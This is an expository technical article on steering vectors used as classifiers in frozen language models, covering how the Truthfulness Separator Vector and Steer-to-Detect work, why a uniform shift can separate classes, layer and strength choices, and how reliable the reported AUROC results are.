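# Steering vectors for classification: learning a shift in a frozen language model's representations to separate two classes

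## What does it mean to steer a model in order to classify?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while the model processes a text. The model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers it learned in training, don't change. Most work on steering vectors aims to change what a model writes, for example to make its prose more cheerful or its answers less prone to popular myths. A smaller and newer line of work uses the same operation to sort texts into two classes, such as true and false answers or human and machine prose. The researcher gives the model a finished text, adds a vector partway through the computation, and looks at the model's final representation of the text. With a well-chosen vector, the representations of the two classes fall in different regions, and a very simple rule can tell them apart.

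### From a text to a vector

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. A stack of layers, 12 of them in that model, then revises these vectors one layer at a time. Write $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector that the model holds for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. This is the token's hidden state, and each layer updates it by addition:

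$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_t^{(\ell)}\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

The update $\Delta$ has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

In the models considered here, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, which is why the formula stops at $h_t$. So only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. After the final layer, the model uses this vector, the final last-token embedding, to compute a probability for every possible next token. A detector can use the same vector as a summary of the text.

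Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the error and then makes that change. Freezing a model leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The error signal still passes back through all the layers, but training changes only what the researcher has attached, such as a classifier on top or a vector in the middle. For the small GPT-2, such a vector has 768 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's 117 million weights.

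### Steering what a model writes

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, used "steering vector" to mean a vector that makes a frozen GPT-2 produce one particular sentence. They started from a random vector, added it to the hidden states, and used gradient descent to raise the probability of the target sentence. Given only a start marker and the trained vector, the model reproduced the sentence almost word for word when they added the vector near the middle of the network. With the vector at layer 6 or 7, the output scored above 99 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap where 100 is a perfect match. It scored 34 with the vector added to the initial token embeddings, and 7 with the vector added just before the output.

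A year later, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the word "Love" and again on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. They then scaled the difference and added it to the activations while the model continued a different prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

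*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) applied the technique to truthfulness. It used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, to look for attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) whose activations differed between true and false answers. Shifting those activations in the "true" direction at every generated token raised the benchmark truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

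Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and takes little compute to apply, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, but its record in generation is mixed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. No activation steering method induced the desired concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also doing more damage to things like fluency, task performance and safety behaviour. This result does not apply directly to classification, because a loss of fluency does no harm when the model isn't being used to generate text.

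### Steering what a detector sees

In classification the text is complete before the vector comes in. It may be an answer that the same model produced a moment ago, or an essay of unknown origin. A frozen model, the observer model, processes it from the first token to the last. At one chosen layer $\ell$ the procedure adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\lambda$, to the hidden state of every token:

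$$h_t^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)} + \lambda v$$

The remaining layers process the shifted hidden states as usual. To get the steered representation, the procedure takes the last token's final-layer vector (or an average over several late tokens and layers) and divides it by its length, leaving only its direction. It then assigns the text to the class closer to this representation in direction.

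A separator vector is a steering vector trained to classify text. Training looks for the vector that makes the correct labels of a set of example texts most probable. The text the model would write with the vector in place does not matter, because no one samples a next token from this pass. Since the weights never changed, removing the vector afterwards restores the original model exactly, and it can generate text as before.

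Papers in this area use terms loosely. *SV-Detect* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, uses "steering vectors" to mean directions that separate the two classes in the activations of an unmodified model. It uses these directions only as features for a classifier and adds nothing to any hidden state, so despite its name, the method reads activations rather than changing them.

Most of the evidence on separator vectors themselves comes from two studies. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a single vector that separates a model's representations of truthful and hallucinated answers. They trained it on 32 or 64 labelled question-answer pairs, depending on the dataset, and then on more answers that the method had labelled itself.

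*Steer-to-Detect* (S2D; Liang and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to detecting whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It trains a separator vector in a frozen observer model, then treats detection as a statistical test, with a threshold set to keep false accusations rare.

### Why the two classes may overlap

A hallucination, in this literature, is a statement that sounds plausible but is factually wrong or unsupported. Park and colleagues define its detection as a binary task on a pair. Let $x_{\text{prompt}}$ be the prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the answer that a model generated. The detector is a function $G$ with

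$$G(x_{\text{prompt}}, \tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is truthful, given the prompt} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pair matters because an answer is rarely true or false by itself. "Sydney" is wrong if the question asks for Australia's capital and right if it asks for the largest city. The definition also doesn't allow for degrees, so an answer with nine correct sentences and an invented one must go into one of the two classes. Park and colleagues tested only short answers, where this is less of a problem.

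The label is hard to read off the final last-token embedding, they argue, because training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and a fluent continuation can be false. "Sydney", for example, fluently continues a sentence about the Australian capital. One can extend this argument to the token after the answer. Once a short answer is complete, the most likely next token is much the same (a full stop or a line break) whether the answer was right or wrong, so next-token training puts little direct pressure on the model to keep the two cases apart in its final layer.

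As evidence, Park and colleagues plot the final embeddings of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, for answers to TruthfulQA questions. The truthful and hallucinated answers overlap heavily in the plot. This is only suggestive, because the plot uses t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to two while trying to keep near neighbours close. Classes that overlap in such a plot can still be separable in the full space.

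There is also evidence that the network contains information about whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, an earlier model of similar size, and the best one classified 83.3% of held-out question-answer pairs correctly. They chose the best head by its score on those same pairs, so the figure is slightly inflated. Classifiers on many other heads did no better than chance. The argument for a separator vector must therefore be that a frozen model has this information but represents it poorly in the final embedding, and that a shift in an earlier layer can make it clearer there.

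### Detector heads and linear probes

The obvious rival to a separator vector is a detector head, which is a classifier that someone trains on a model's hidden states as they are. Its simplest form is the linear probe. It gives each coordinate of the hidden state a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^\top h + b)}}$$

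Here $\theta$ holds one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is a constant. The probe splits the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. Larger heads can produce curved boundaries. SAPLMA, a detector by Azaria and Mitchell that Park and colleagues use for comparison, is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

A classification head and a separator vector can have equally few parameters; a linear probe on a 768-number hidden state has 769. Training a head moves the boundary between fixed representations, whereas training a separator vector moves the representations themselves, because the shift is applied at an earlier layer and passes through the remaining layers before classification. Whether this improves accuracy has to be tested by experiment.

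### Scoring a detector

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and a threshold turns it into a verdict. Lowering the threshold catches more machine-written texts but also flags more human ones. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly flags.

Researchers often report AUROC to avoid committing to one threshold. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

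A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail when few false alarms are allowed, though. Suppose a detector scores 100 machine-written and 100 human texts. It gives its highest scores to five of the human texts, the next highest to all 100 machine texts, and the lowest to the other 95 human texts. Every machine text outscores 95 of the 100 human texts, so the AUROC is 95%. If only one false alarm is allowed, the threshold has to be above the second-highest human score. No machine text scores that high, so the detector catches none of them.

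Suppose a second detector ranks 95 of 100 machine texts at the top, then all the human texts, then the other five machine texts. Its AUROC is also 95%, and it catches those 95 machine texts with no false alarms.

Real detectors can differ almost as sharply. Liang and Li tested several existing tools on ChatGPT output and 1,000 human texts. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had nearly identical AUROCs, 94.70% and 94.71%. But at a false positive rate of 1% (ten human texts wrongly flagged), Fast-DetectGPT detected 51.9% of the machine-written texts and Binoculars detected 90.7%. SpecDetect++ had an AUROC of 94.19% and detected 38.9%.

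Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high. A university that screens 10,000 honest essays will accuse 100 honest students at that rate, and one student at a rate of 0.01%. Liang and Li report the true positive rate at both of these false positive rates, alongside AUROC. Park and colleagues report only AUROC for TSV, which doesn't show how many hallucinations it would catch at a low false positive rate.

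## How can adding the same vector to every input separate two classes?

TSV and S2D add one fixed vector to every text, whatever class the text belongs to. At first sight this shouldn't help. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average hidden states of the two classes at the layer where the vector goes in. After the addition, the gap between them is

$$(m_1 + v) - (m_0 + v) = m_1 - m_0$$

which is exactly what it was before. The same holds for any two individual texts: both move by $v$, so the distance between them stays the same. A linear probe at that layer gains nothing either. The shift changes its weighted sum by the same amount, $\theta^\top v$, for every text, and the probe can cancel this by adjusting its constant $b$.

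Any gain must come from what happens after the addition, in the remaining layers or in the detector's final division by length.

### Why direction matters

In a two-dimensional example, a text of one class has the hidden state (10, 1) and a text of the other has (10, −1). Seen as arrows from the origin, both point almost straight along the first axis, about 11 degrees apart. Adding (−9, 0) to both gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart. The distance between the two points is still 2, but the shift has removed most of the first coordinate, which they share, so the second coordinate, in which they differ, now has much more effect on their direction.

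A linear probe could separate the original pair by checking the sign of the second coordinate. A rule that picks the closer of two reference directions could also separate them, but with less confidence. TSV computes a text's cosine similarity to each class's reference direction, multiplies the difference by 10, and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function, as a linear probe does. If each text in the example serves as the reference for its own class, adding the vector raises the probability of the correct class from 55% to more than 99.9%. The ranking of the two texts doesn't change, so the AUROC is 100% before and after.

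The wider angle can have a larger effect when further processing follows. Llama and Qwen models divide each hidden state by its root-mean-square size (RMSNorm) before every attention and feed-forward step. If a vector is added halfway through the network, the shifted hidden states therefore go through many such divisions, and each time the next step works with the altered directions.

The detector's final step, dividing each representation by its length, probably does little to separate the classes. Liang and Li measured the lengths of unsteered representations in three models and found them tightly concentrated, with a mean of around 18.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. Dividing vectors of nearly equal length by their length is almost the same as multiplying them all by one constant. If steered representations also have nearly equal lengths, the classes must already be separated before this step.

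### How the later layers treat the shift

Write $h(x)$ for the hidden states of text $x$ at the chosen layer, and $F$ for everything that happens to them afterwards, including all the normalisation. A small shift then changes the final representation roughly as follows:

$$F(h(x) + v) \approx F(h(x)) + J(x)\,v$$

Here $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final representation changes as one coordinate of the shift grows. Averaging over the texts of each class gives the new gap between the class means:

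$$\text{new gap} \approx \text{old gap} + (\bar J_1 - \bar J_0)\,v$$

If $F$ were linear, every text would have the same Jacobian and the last term would be zero. So, to a first approximation, the shift moves the class means apart only if the average of $J(x)\,v$ differs between the classes. The shift can also bring the texts of one class closer together, but only if $J(x)\,v$ varies from text to text.

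A ReLU, one of the simplest nonlinear units in neural networks, shows how the same shift can affect two classes differently. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose its input is −1 for texts of one class and 1 for texts of the other. Its outputs are then 0 and 1. Adding 0.5 to both inputs gives outputs of 0 and 1.5. Only the second output changes, because the ReLU's slope is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second.

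The two arrows behave similarly. After the vectors are scaled to length one, the second coordinate of (10, 1) falls by about 0.01 for each unit added to the first coordinate, while that of (10, −1) rises by about the same amount. Lowering the first coordinate therefore moves the second coordinates apart. For the whole shift of −9, the formula predicts second coordinates of 0.19 and −0.19, but the true values are 0.71 and −0.71. The approximation gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the change, because the slopes grow as the shared component shrinks.

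The formula can also miss an effect entirely. If a ReLU receives −3 and −1, both outputs and both slopes are 0, so the formula predicts that a shift will do nothing. Yet adding 2 to both inputs gives outputs of 0 and 1, so a probe on the output can now tell the two classes apart. Cases like this are the best argument for a separator vector, because the shift preserves a difference that the later layers would otherwise discard.

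However, a probe on the input to that ReLU could have distinguished −3 from −1 without the shift. In general, the steered representation depends on the text only through hidden states that the model computed before the vector was added, so the shift cannot add information about the class.

Training looks for a shift that exploits differences between the Jacobians. Liang and Li derive the gradient that it follows. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the prototypes, the estimated mean directions of the steered representations of machine and human texts. Let $q_1(x)$ and $q_0(x)$ be the probabilities that the detector currently gives to the two classes. With equally many texts in each class, the gradient is

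$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^\top \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[q_0(x)\,J(x) \mid \text{machine}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q_1(x)\,J(x) \mid \text{human}\big] \Big)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Each text's Jacobian counts in proportion to the probability that the detector gives to the wrong class, so doubtful and misclassified texts have the most influence. In the idealised setting of the derivation, these probabilities have the same average in both classes. If all texts shared one Jacobian, the two terms would then cancel, and the vector, which starts at zero in S2D, would never move.

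### How far the classes move in practice

Liang and Li measured the effect of a trained vector on 512 new pairs of human and machine texts, with Llama-3-8B as the observer model. For each text, they computed how far the vector moved the final representation along the detection direction, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, where a positive number means movement towards the machine side. The average was −1.671 for human texts and 0.388 for machine texts.

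The two classes moved in opposite directions along this line, which widened the gap between their averages by 2.059. A uniform shift would have moved both classes by the same amount and left the gap unchanged. About four fifths of the widening came from the vector pushing human texts away, and the rest came from it pulling machine texts in.

These movements are large. Both prototypes have length one, so the difference between them has length at most 2. For human texts to move by 1.671 along this difference, their representations must turn by at least 49 degrees on average. The Jacobian formula can explain why the classes respond differently to a small shift, but it probably can't predict where a shift this large will move them.

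The measurement is biased toward steered texts because the prototypes come from steered representations. Unsteered texts may look poorly separated along this line but be well separated along another. The averages also don't show how spread out the texts in each class are.

### Which layer to use

Both studies found that the depth at which the vector is added matters a good deal. This suggests that the final division by length does not produce most of the separation. If it did, a vector added just before that division would work about as well as one added earlier.

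Park and colleagues trained vectors at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model. Results on TruthfulQA were best between the 4th and 10th layers and declined at later ones. For their main experiments, they chose a layer for each dataset by its performance on a validation set. Liang and Li found that very early layers of the same model did much worse than intermediate ones, then repeated the search over layers on three other Llama models of different sizes.

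| Study | Observer model | Layers in model | Layer chosen | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4 to 9, by dataset | 13–28% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 4 to 11, by dataset | 14–39% |
| Park and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 23 | 48% |
| Park and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 31 | 39% |
| Liang and Li | Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 4 | 25% |
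| Liang and Li | Llama-3-8B | 32 | 12 | 38% |
| Liang and Li | Llama-3-70B | 80 | 40 | 50% |

S2D works well across a range of layers. Liang and Li counted a layer as good if its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% was within ten percentage points of the model's best, and if the scores of human and machine texts overlapped by no more than 2.5%. The good layers were 4 to 6 in the smallest model, 8 to 16 in the middle one and 20 to 50 in the largest. The best relative depth rose with model size, but three models are too few to establish that this holds generally.

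Adding the vector at a late layer works less well partly because it changes fewer of the hidden states that S2D averages. By default, S2D averages those from the last eight layers, so in a 32-layer model a vector added at layer 28 cannot affect layers 25 to 27. This can't be the whole explanation, because layers 20 and 24 also fell outside the good range, even though vectors added there affect all eight averaged layers. Under the Jacobian account, another reason is that fewer layers remain after the vector is added, which leaves less nonlinear processing in which the classes could come to react differently to it.

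It is less clear why very early layers also do badly. A shift there may disrupt processing that has to happen before the text's class becomes recognisable. Subramani and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used steering vectors to make GPT-2 reproduce sentences. The vectors worked best when added in the middle of the network.

Both studies compared adding the vector to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream within a layer, and found only small differences. This is to be expected, because each layer adds its feed-forward output to the residual stream, so a constant added to that output (in effect a bias term) reaches the stream unchanged. A constant added to the attention output joins the stream half a layer earlier.

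### What the strength setting does

Unlike S2D, TSV multiplies its vector by a strength $\lambda$. Park and colleagues tried strengths of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 and got the best results at 5. Their explanation is that a weak shift gives too little signal to separate the classes, while a very strong one dominates the representation and disrupts it.

Training can produce a vector $v$ of any length, so multiplying it by $\lambda$ makes no new detector possible. If the ideal shift is $u$, training can reach it with $v = u/5$ when $\lambda = 5$ and with $v = u$ when $\lambda = 1$. The multiplier does change how fast training moves the shift. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the shift $\lambda v$, then the gradient with respect to $v$ is $\lambda g$. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $v$ by $\eta\lambda g$ and the shift by $\eta\lambda^2 g$. For the same $g$, each step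 in the shift is therefore 25 times as long with $\lambda = 5$ as with $\lambda = 1$.

TSV uses AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the gradient so that each coordinate of $v$ moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, so the factor is about 5 instead of 25. Strength also multiplies TSV's random starting vector.

The speed matters because training is short. On TruthfulQA, TSV starts with 32 labelled answers and a batch size of 128, so each of the first 20 passes through the data is a single step. The method then adds 128 answers it has labelled itself, so each of the next 20 passes takes two steps, for a total of 60. At a learning rate of 0.005, each coordinate of $v$ can move about 0.3 over those steps. The shift can therefore change by about 1.5 per coordinate at a strength of 5, but only about 0.03 at a strength of 0.1.

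So the poor results at low strength may only mean that training ended before the shift was big enough. Retuning the learning rate for each strength would show whether this is the reason. S2D has no multiplier and takes smaller steps, of 0.001 each, but it takes about 1,280 of them, so each coordinate can move about 1.3 in total. This is close to the figure for TSV at its preferred strength.

After training, when the vector is fixed, changing its strength changes the result. In the two-coordinate example, adding (−9, 0) puts the arrows 90 degrees apart, and adding (−10, 0) makes them point in opposite directions. Adding (−20, 0) gives (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), which are again 11 degrees apart.

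### What the vector means

A separator vector has one number for each coordinate of a hidden state, so a common way to interpret it is to compare it with the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. In its last step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of the final hidden state and that token's vector. If a separator vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the vectors of a few telltale words, this would suggest that it is related to those words.

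Liang and Li made this comparison for their vector in Llama-3-8B and found no such words. The tokens that aligned best with it were a mixture of word fragments and pieces of various languages. The largest cosine, ignoring sign, was 0.074, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Hidden states in this model have 4,096 coordinates and the vocabulary holds roughly 128,000 tokens, so the largest cosine for a random vector would typically also be around 0.07.

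They also ran the model with and without the vector and recorded how each token's logit changed. The tokens whose changes differed most between machine and human texts included "aforementioned", "plethora", "subsequently" and "concurrently", which suggests a link with formal writing. The link is tentative, because anyone who picks the most extreme words from such a large vocabulary has a good chance of seeing a theme in them.

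The cosines did not predict these changes. Their rank correlation, where 0 means no relation, was 0.061 with the average logit change and −0.035 with the difference between the two classes. The top 50 tokens in the two lists did not overlap. This fits the Jacobian account. Comparing $v$ with the vocabulary treats it as if it reached the output unchanged, but about 20 layers transform it on the way, and they do so differently for each text.

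A separator vector may not have a single meaning. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, compared output-steering vectors derived from seven kinds of training prompt. Vectors for the same target behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. If this is also true of separator vectors, we can learn little about the task from the coordinates of any one of them. A simple check would be to train several vectors on the same texts from different random starts and measure the angles between them.

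### Does a direction that separates classes also control the output?

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether pushing a model along a direction that distinguishes true answers from false ones would make it give true answers. They used seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion weights. They asked each model 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to tell from its hidden states whether its answer was right. At the layer where the probe worked best, they took the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. They then added this difference to the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model began its answer, at six strengths in both directions.

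The intervention corrected no wrong answers in any model at any strength. Roy and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot decide between them. The direction may accompany errors without helping to cause them, or intervening at one layer and one position may have been too narrow.

There are reasons to favor the explanation that the test was too narrow. The reported accuracies imply that the models gave about 2,400 wrong answers in total. Disturbing a model six times on each of these should correct a few by luck, so the fact that none were corrected suggests that the shift barely changed what the models wrote. The directions were also weak, since no probe reached an AUROC of 73%. The test was also hard to pass, because a model cannot produce a fact it has never learned, however truthful its internal state. Li and colleagues did make a model's answers more truthful by steering, but they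 changed selected attention heads at every generated token.

Braun's thesis found a closer link between separation and control in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. Where the activations for the two kinds of answer were better separated along the steering direction, adding the vector changed the model's choices more reliably. Steering may succeed more easily on these questions than on forgotten or unknown facts because the model only has to change its preference between the options it is given. The result is a correlation across behaviours, so it doesn't imply that every separating direction gives control.

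A separator vector is even less likely to control a model's output, because it isn't trained to point from falsehood towards truth. Adding TSV while the model generates text might make its answers better, worse or just odd.

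## How well does it detect hallucinated answers?

Park and colleagues tested TSV on answers that open models gave to short factual questions. In the eight main tests (two models, four datasets), its AUROC ranged from 73.8% to 87.3%, and it beat every detector that used no labels. It kept that lead in all the variations they tried, but its AUROC changed by around ten points in some cases when the source of the labels or the size of the model changed.

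### The experiment

The questions came from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA (quiz questions), SciQ (science questions) and NQ Open (questions that real users asked). Park and colleagues kept a quarter of each dataset for testing and 100 questions for validation. Apart from a few labelled examples, they treated the rest as unlabelled.

| Dataset | Questions | Test questions | Labelled training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
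| TruthfulQA | 817 | about 204 | 32 |
| TriviaQA | 9,960 | 2,490 | 64 |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 250 | 64 |
| NQ Open | 3,610 | about 902 | 64 |

Park and colleagues also needed labels for the validation questions, which they used to choose the layer and the training settings. The TruthfulQA result therefore depends on 132 labelled answers, not 32.

Each model received the question with an instruction to answer concisely, and TSV scored one answer per question. The paper describes the decoding both as greedy, which takes the most probable token at each step, and as a beam search that tracks five candidate answers. Both methods usually give a high-probability answer, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

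Park and colleagues labeled answers as true or false using BLEURT, a trained model that scores how similar two texts are. They counted an answer as truthful if its similarity to the dataset's reference answer exceeded a threshold, such as 0.5. This method takes little effort, but it can reject a correct answer in unusual words or accept a wrong one that copies most of the reference's phrasing.

### Results against detectors that need no labels

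Perplexity, the simplest competing method, summarises the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and low probabilities suggest a hallucination. Semantic entropy samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability of a "true" reply as the score. HaloScope searches the hidden states of unlabelled answers for directions that seem to mark hallucinations, uses those directions to guess labels, and trains a classifier on the guessed labels.

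These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 71.4 | 76.3 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| | Semantic entropy | 59.4 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
| | Self-evaluation | 67.8 | 50.9 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| | HaloScope | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |
| | TSV | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 65.1 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
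| | Semantic entropy | 66.1 | 58.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| | Self-evaluation | 73.7 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| | HaloScope | 81.3 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.7 |
| | TSV | 87.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 73.8 |

Two other label-free methods each beat these four in one test with Llama. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers, reached 80.2% on TriviaQA. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction in pairs of contrasting statements, reached 77.1% on SciQ. When these two are included, TSV's lead over the best label-free method ranged from 3.8 to 13.4 points and averaged 8.1.

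TSV should do somewhat better than these methods because only TSV had labels. SAPLMA, a classifier that also learns from labels, is a closer comparison. When Park and colleagues labelled all the training answers, TSV's AUROC rose by only 1.3 to 4.4 points, and on NQ Open it stayed below 80% with both models.

The label-free scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors under one protocol, with labels from GPT-4o-mini. With an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity averaged 76.0% over eight question-answering datasets and HaloScope averaged 60.6%. In the TSV experiment, HaloScope scored higher, averaging 71.4% over the four datasets compared with about 63% for perplexity. TSV's senior author is also a co-author of *OpenHalDet*, but the benchmark leaves out TSV, so it doesn't show how TSV would rank under the common protocol.

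Park and colleagues also ran TSV on an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and compared it with the results published for that model in the HaloScope paper. TSV led HaloScope by 7.8 points on TriviaQA but by only 2.3 on TruthfulQA, where its lead had been 13.6 with Llama-3.1-8B. HaloScope may suit the older model better, but the small lead is a reason not to rely heavily on any single margin.

### How precise are these figures?

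The paper reports a TruthfulQA result of 84.2 ± 0.2 for TSV with Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.2 is the standard deviation over three random seeds, so it reflects randomness in training but not in which questions ended up in the test set, which matters much more with only 204 test questions.

Hanley and McNeil's formula from 1982 estimates this sampling error. For an AUROC of $A$, measured on $n_1$ truthful and $n_0$ hallucinated answers, the standard error satisfies

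$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_0 - A^2)}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random truthful answers both outscore a random hallucinated one, and $Q_0 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that a random truthful answer outscores two random hallucinated ones. With $A = 0.842$ and 102 answers in each class, the standard error is 0.028, so the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 90%.

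Under the same assumption of equal classes, the standard error for TSV with Llama is about 2.4 points on SciQ, 1.6 on NQ Open and 0.8 on TriviaQA. So the smallest lead in the main tests, 3.8 points over SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA, is among the better established, at about three times its standard error. The 12.8-point lead over perplexity on TruthfulQA is also nearly three times its standard error, but the 6.0-point lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA with Qwen is only about 1.5 times. These ratios treat the detectors' errors as independent, which makes them somewhat too low, because the detectors scored the same answers and part of the error cancels in the difference.

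The sampling error in AUROC can be much larger when correct and hallucinated answers are very unequal in number. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on 200 TriviaQA questions with two small models, which answered 12 and 5 questions correctly. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 13 to 36 points wide, and a different detector ranked first for each model.

### Changing the labels

Park and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o saw the question and decided whether the model's answer was consistent with any of the reference answers. They also tested two larger models with the original BLEURT labels. The table gives TSV's AUROC for both variations, with its lead over the best of perplexity, CCS and HaloScope in brackets.

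| Model family and dataset | Smaller model, BLEURT | Smaller model, GPT-4o | Larger model, BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, TruthfulQA | 84.2 (+12.8) | 75.1 (+9.3) | 76.6 (+9.2) |
| Llama-3.1, SciQ | 85.8 (+8.7) | 81.6 (+14.7) | 75.0 (+14.7) |
| Qwen-2.5, TruthfulQA | 87.3 (+6.0) | 87.2 (+23.8) | 83.6 (+9.0) |
| Qwen-2.5, SciQ | 82.0 (+5.4) | 85.6 (+8.6) | 89.7 (+9.7) |

With GPT-4o's labels, TSV's AUROC on Llama fell by 9.1 points on TruthfulQA and 4.2 on SciQ. On Qwen, it barely changed on one dataset and rose by 3.6 points on the other. TSV's lead over the label-free methods grew in three of the four cases, mostly because those methods did worse. For example, HaloScope's AUROC on TruthfulQA with Qwen fell from 81.3% to 63.4%.

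So TSV's lead over these methods is fairly robust to the choice of judge, but its 84% score on TruthfulQA depends on which judge is used. It is unclear whether GPT-4o also relabelled the 32 training answers. If it labelled only the test answers, part of the drop may come from training and testing on different definitions of truth.

A comparison with human judgements would help decide between the two figures. In *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026) checked their own labels this way. The labels came from text matching, GPT-4o-mini and a model that tests whether one text implies another. Human judges agreed with 96% of a sample of 800. Park and colleagues report no similar check for BLEURT or GPT-4o.

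### Larger models

With the larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-14B, AUROC was higher than with the smaller models in one case and lower in three. It rose from 82.0% to 89.7% with Qwen on SciQ, which the paper cites as an example when it describes the results as an improvement. It fell by 3.7 points with Qwen on TruthfulQA and by 7.6 and 10.8 points with Llama. The 3.7-point drop is within sampling error, but the 10.8-point drop is hard to explain that way.

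HaloScope did worse in the same three cases, and TSV kept a lead of at least 9 points throughout. This suggests that the larger models' mistakes were harder for any of these methods to detect, perhaps because they were more plausible. Tuning may also have contributed, since Park and colleagues chose most of TSV's training settings on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, then used them for every other model and dataset.

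### What can a detector learn from the labels?

A high AUROC shows that a detector's scores agree with the labels, but those scores may depend on something that merely tends to accompany true answers, such as their style.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, found a possible shortcut of this kind in TruthfulQA. He took one true and one false answer to each question from the dataset, converted the texts to vectors with a general-purpose text-embedding model, and trained a logistic regression on the vectors. It reached an AUROC of 73.1% without access to the hidden states of a model that had written the answers. Marín attributes this to style, since the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and the false ones short and blunt. But the classifier could also have learned to recognise the subject matter of popular myths.

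This doesn't carry over directly to TSV, because Marín's answers came with the dataset, while Park and colleagues used answers that one model wrote under one instruction. But labelling answers with BLEURT may reintroduce the same shortcut. If the reference answers are hedged, a hedged answer may get a higher similarity score and so be more likely to count as truthful. A detector could then do well by recognising hedging. The drop under GPT-4o's labels with Llama fits this explanation, but the steady result with Qwen does not.

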